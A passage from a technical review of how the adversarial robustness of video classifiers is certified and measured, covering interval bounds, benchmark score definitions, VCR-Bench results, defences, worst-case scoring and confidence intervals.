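Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the simplest ways to obtain a certificate. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, then computes a range for every unit in each layer. If the lowest possible logit for the true class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, the label cannot change.

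IBP ignores how units depend on each other, so its ranges are often too wide. Suppose an input x can vary from −1 to 1, two units both output x, and the true class's margin is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second. The two units always cancel, so the margin is always 0.5. But IBP allows the first unit to be −1 while the second is 1, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin. It therefore fails to certify the input, even though no attack within this range can change its classification.

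Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, computed upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius of individual UCF101 videos. This radius is the distance from a video to its nearest adversarial example, which they measured in the optical flow between frames instead of the pixel values. Any adversarial example that a gradient-based search finds gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, they searched a grid of flow changes, working outwards from the original. They used a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change, to choose a grid fine enough to cover the gaps between its points.

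For a video of a hammer throw, the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 iterations and the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000. The bounds differ by a factor of about 107, so robustness remained undecided for most of the distances of interest. Computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame, and updating the lower bound could take hours once the search had grown. Distances in optical flow also do not convert into a pixel budget such as 8/255.

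Newer methods certify against pixel changes, but mostly on small models. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, tested a 3D convolutional network that sorts 30-frame clips of 32 × 32 pixels into five UCF101 classes. Their method, STBP, computes exact ranges for the first layer and can use a Lipschitz constant for the rest. The network's clean accuracy is 74.41%, and the table gives its certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP with tighter bounds. The budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

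| ε | ε (× 1/255) | IBP | CROWN-IBP | STBP | STBP, patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.255 | 0.0% | 2.07% | 18.36% | 19.36% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0255 | 20.03% | 49.93% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00255 | 26.36% | 63.48% | 67.3% | 71.81% |

The budgets in the last three rows are below 0.5/255, so an 8-bit video cannot store the perturbations they allow. At 2.55/255, STBP certified only 7.3% of the videos, or 12.3% if the attacker could change only patches.

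STBP gets its tighter ranges by assuming that some pixels share the same change across frames. The weights for those pixels can then partly cancel, as in the earlier linear example. An attacker with this restriction is weaker than one who changes every frame independently, because every shared perturbation is also a permitted clip-wide one, although Varghese and colleagues describe the restricted attacker as more powerful. A certificate against shared patterns therefore gives no lower bound on accuracy under clip-wide PGD. Their results do not make clear whether the 7.3% assumes sharing, and they include no accuracy under PGD, so the gap between the two bounds is unknown for this network.

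Another method, VideoStar, covers perturbations across the whole clip. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a general verification program under the name VolumeStar. VideoStar describes the permitted inputs as the original video plus a weighted sum of other videos, with limits on the weights. If each of these other videos changes one pixel value and each weight lies between −ε and ε, the permitted inputs are exactly those within an L-infinity budget of ε over all frames.

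Varghese and colleagues quote VideoStar's results on 215 short videos made from pictures of traffic signs. It verified 91.16% of them at 1/255, 74.88% at 2/255 and 57.21% at 3/255, and the average running time rose from 222 to 1,044 seconds. They compare these figures with 99.98%, 93.1% and 91.2% for a version of STBP that took less than 0.2 seconds. That version only samples possible outputs, so its figures are estimates, as the paper says, not certificates. They are also not robust accuracies, because robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on clean videos, which was only 71.23%. The 99.98% figure cannot be a share of 215 videos either, since 214 videos would be 99.53% and 215 would be 100%.

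### Scores and their denominators

Suppose a model classifies C of N clean test videos correctly, and an attack turns S of those C into errors. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{S}{C} \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C-S}{N}$$

and therefore

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}\Big(1-\frac{S}{C}\Big) = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

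Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate if the success rate is measured only on videos the model classifies correctly before the attack, and if every clean error counts as a failure, even when the attack happens to correct it. For UniFormerV2, a video transformer, *VCR-Bench* reports a clean accuracy of 86.73% and an attack success rate of 68.89%. This gives 0.8673 × (1 − 0.6889) = 0.2698, which matches the benchmark's robust accuracy of 26.98%.

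Other definitions can give very different numbers for the same attack. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean videos correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 80. Of the 20 videos the model already misclassified, the attack accidentally corrects two, changes five from one wrong label to another, and leaves 13 with the same wrong label.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
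| Robust accuracy | (80 − 60) / 100 | 20% |
| Accuracy on the perturbed videos | (20 + 2) / 100 | 22% |
| Attack success rate | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Share of perturbed videos misclassified | 78 / 100 | 78% |
| Share of labels changed | (60 + 2 + 5) / 100 | 67% |
| Fall in accuracy | 80 − 22 | 58 points |

Papers use "fooling rate" for several of these measures. Wei, Zhu and Su define their fooling ratio as the percentage of adversarial videos that the model misclassifies, but do not say whether they first removed the videos it already got wrong. Including those videos raises the rate most when the classifier is inaccurate. *VCR-Bench* reports a clean accuracy of 46.96% for R(2+1)D, an attack success rate of 76.92% and a robust accuracy of 10.84%. If clean errors also counted as successes, the attack's success rate would be 89.16%, and leaving the videos unchanged would have a success rate of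 53.04%.

A model can have a low attack success rate and still be of little use under attack. A classifier that labels every video "archery" has a success rate of zero, because no perturbation can change its answer, but it is right only on archery videos. In *VCR-Bench*, TSM and VideoMAEv2 have almost identical robust accuracies, 28.45% and 28.59%, even though the success rate is 54.91% for TSM and 66.02% for VideoMAEv2. The attack changes a larger share of VideoMAEv2's correct answers, but VideoMAEv2 classifies 84.12% of clean videos correctly and TSM only 63.09%.

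### The averages in *VCR-Bench*

*VCR-Bench* makes comparisons easier by running different models and attacks through the same software. It includes 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences, although the published tables cover only some of them. The main experiments use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos and a fixed rule for choosing frames. White-box attacks have a budget of 8/255. Iterative attacks run for 20 steps in the white-box setting and 200 in the black-box setting.

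The main table covers 19 models. Each score is an average over all the attacks that the benchmark ran on that model. These are six of them:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
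| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

None of the clean accuracies is a whole percentage, although a single test on 100 videos would give one. The number of usable videos may have varied between runs. The product formula need not hold for averages over runs. If one run has 100% clean accuracy and a 100% success rate, and another has 50% and 0%, the average robust accuracy is 25%, but the formula applied to the averages gives 37.5%. The formula still fits all 19 models to within rounding, so *VCR-Bench* probably pooled the counts or calculated one average from the others.

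The benchmark's second table gives results for each attack, combined across models. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and AMI-FGSM are related gradient attacks. StAdv shifts pixels to slightly different positions instead of adding noise. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on fooling models that rate image quality. The last column gives approximate clean accuracy, calculated by dividing robust accuracy by one minus the success rate. All other figures are robust accuracies.

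| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AMI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | Zhang (DISTS) | Zhang (LPIPS) | Clean, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% | 74% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 6.8% | 74% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 63.5% | 4.1% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 4.4% | 68% |
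| Rotate | 14.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 8.0% | 69% |
| Temporal shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 3.6% | 74% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 60.5% | 2.9% | 70% |

Without a defence, the models keep 5.2% accuracy under I-FGSM and 67.0% under StAdv. The average over all seven attacks is 23.7%, but it falls to 6.8% without StAdv and Zhang (DISTS). Including these two weak attacks raises the average even though the models are the same.

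The implied clean accuracy of the undefended models is also inconsistent across the table, at about 74% in six of the attack columns but only about 54% in the Zhang (LPIPS) column. That column probably covers a different set of models, so its 3.8% is not evidence that this attack is stronger than I-FGSM.

### How robust is TAdaFormer?

*VCR-Bench* singles out TAdaFormer because its average robust accuracy of 40.38% is almost 12 percentage points above the next best model's, and suggests that the way it combines information over time makes it harder to attack. But TAdaFormer's clean accuracy is 79.96%, so its average would be almost the same if half the attacks reduced its accuracy to zero and the rest had no effect. The average is therefore compatible with a robust accuracy of zero under the strongest attack.

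TAdaFormer may also have been tested against an easier mix of attacks. *VCR-Bench* notes that some combinations of models and attacks may be incompatible, and a model that isn't tested against a strong attack gets a higher average. The result for I-FGSM alone, on the same videos as the other models, would be much more informative.

The iteration counts are another reason for caution. Attacks on TAdaFormer averaged 18.86 iterations, compared with 12.53 for UniFormerV2, and many may have reached the 20-step limit while still making progress. *VCR-Bench* interprets TAdaFormer's larger average distortion as a sign that successful attacks on it must be more visible, but longer runs also tend to change more pixels by larger amounts within the same budget. Running the attacks for 200 steps with several restarts would help to distinguish real robustness from attacks that stopped too early.

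### What the defences achieve

Temporal shuffling barely helps against I-FGSM, raising accuracy from 5.2% for the undefended models to 5.3%. This agrees with the earlier finding that shuffling stops working once the attacker accounts for it. Shuffling helps more against the Korhonen attack, raising accuracy from 9.2% to 24.9%, but an attacker could use I-FGSM instead.

Rotation gives the highest accuracy against I-FGSM, at 14.0%, but lowers accuracy on clean videos by about five points. Temporal median filtering, which takes the median of neighbouring frames, lowers accuracy under all seven attacks. Cropping and resizing raises average accuracy from 23.7% to 35.1%, mostly because of its gain against one attack, Korhonen. Its gain against I-FGSM is only four points.

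These results may still overstate how well the defences work. *VCR-Bench* uses adaptive attacks when a defence is differentiable or has a differentiable approximation, and otherwise attacks the undefended classifier. According to the paper, the non-adaptive results are marked, but the defence table contains no marks, so readers cannot tell which kind of attack produced the 14.0% for rotation.

### The worst case for each video

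AutoAttack's rule, which counts an input as correct only if it survives every attack, suits any evaluation with several attacks. Let c be 1 if the model classifies video i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_{i,a} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,a} \;\le\; \text{average over attacks}$$

The first expression is the accuracy when each video is subjected to the attack most effective against it, and the second is the accuracy under the single attack that is most effective overall. The two can differ greatly. If one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 videos and another fools it on the last 50, its accuracy is 50% under each attack, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the per-video worst case because a real attacker can try every method on each input.

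For MultiBN, the lowest accuracy under any single attack was 44.3%, but accuracy fell to 34.8% when each video was scored under the attack that worked best against it. Lo and Patel describe a similar choice in adversarial training between two earlier schemes. One adds up the losses from all types of attack, while the other trains only on the attack with the highest loss for each example. The second scheme optimises the same kind of worst case that an evaluation should report.

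A worst-case score should include only attacks from the threat model it is meant to measure. If a researcher combines PGD at 8/255 with a warping attack such as StAdv, the result measures robustness to both kinds of change and is no longer a bound for the L-infinity budget alone. *VCR-Bench* records the outcome for each video, so its maintainers could calculate worst-case scores for any group of attacks without rerunning them.

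### Uncertainty from small samples

A test on 100 videos estimates accuracy on the much larger set from which they came. If p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of videos, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \qquad \text{with } z = 1.96$$

The table applies it to a measured robust accuracy of 40%.

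| Videos tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 25% to 58% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% |
| 3,783 (the UCF101 test set) | 38% to 42% |

VideoPure's robust accuracy of 73.3% under AutoAttack was measured on 30 videos, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 86%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many videos. A measured accuracy of 0% on 100 videos is still compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 4% under the attack used.

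Running more attacks on the same 100 videos does not remove this uncertainty, because the sample may contain unusually easy or difficult videos. Choosing the best of many models also biases its measured accuracy upward. If 19 models all had a true accuracy of 25% and each faced a separate sample of 100 videos, the best of them would typically score about 33%. Testing every model on the same videos, as *VCR-Bench* does, reduces this bias but does not eliminate it.

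Two models can also be compared better when they are tested on the same videos. Suppose model A keeps 40 correct labels out of 100 and model B keeps 30. Their separate intervals, 31% to 50% and 22% to 40%, overlap. If A is correct on all of B's 30 videos and on ten more, all ten differences favour A. Chance alone would produce a result this one-sided only about 0.2% of the time. But if A alone is correct on 25 videos and B alone on 15, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Both cases give the same two percentages, so researchers need to publish the results for each video.

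A confidence interval covers only the error from sampling videos. If a model still classifies 40 of 100 videos correctly under PGD, its accuracy under that version of PGD is likely between 31% and 50%. Its true robust accuracy may be far below 31% if PGD missed many adversarial examples.

### Accuracy at several budgets

The ranking of two defences can depend on the budget ε, as it did for the bird photographs. A curve of robust accuracy against ε shows where the ranking changes and whether a model's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

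The curve also helps expose faulty attacks. It should equal clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rise as ε increases. At ε = 128/255, the attacker can turn every pixel of every video the same grey. A deterministic classifier must then give all the videos the same label, which can be correct for only one class. On a test set with equal numbers of videos from all 400 Kinetics classes, that is an accuracy of at most 0.25%. If measured accuracy is much higher, the attack is not working properly.

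PGD can still produce a curve that rises in places, as it did for the KITTI detector, because each search can miss perturbations that fool the model. Carrying errors forward from smaller budgets to larger ones corrects this. If an attack fools the model on a video at 4/255, the same perturbation is valid at 8/255, so the video also counts as an error there. This lowers the curve wherever the search at the larger budget missed an error found at a smaller one.

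### Checks on the attack

Besides the accuracy curve, Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing iterative attacks with single-step ones and white-box attacks with black-box ones, as Lo and Patel did for MultiBN. Random noise of the same size should be much less effective than any of these attacks. Researchers should also run the attack for longer to see whether accuracy is still falling, and try a gradient-free attack in case the gradients are misleading.

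Carlini and colleagues also recommend releasing the code and model weights so that other researchers can test the reported upper bound with a stronger attack. For video, a useful release also specifies how to decode the files and choose the frames, since a different clip can change both clean and robust accuracy.

The table lists what a report on a video model's robustness should state and the mistake that each item helps to prevent.

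| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether the score comes from an attack, a certificate or sampling | Treating an upper bound or an estimate as a guarantee |
| Clean accuracy on the same videos | Missing a defence's cost, or mistaking clean errors for successful attacks |
| The formula and denominator of each score | Comparing different kinds of "fooling rate" |
| Type of perturbation, budget and pixel scale | Comparing attackers with different powers |
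| Frame sampling, crops and voting rule | Attacking one clip but scoring another |
| Loss, step size, steps, starting point and restarts | Mistaking a weak search for a robust model |
| Whether gradients pass through the defence | Crediting a defence that the attacker ignored |
| Accuracy under each attack and the per-video worst case | Letting weak attacks raise the average |
| Accuracy at several budgets, including a very large one | Missing a broken attack or a change in ranking |
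| Number of videos, how they were chosen and a confidence interval | Mistaking chance for a difference between models |
| Whether the attack survives saving as an ordinary video file | Assuming that a change to the tensor is a usable attack |
| Code, weights and the outcome for each video | Leaving others unable to test the upper bound |
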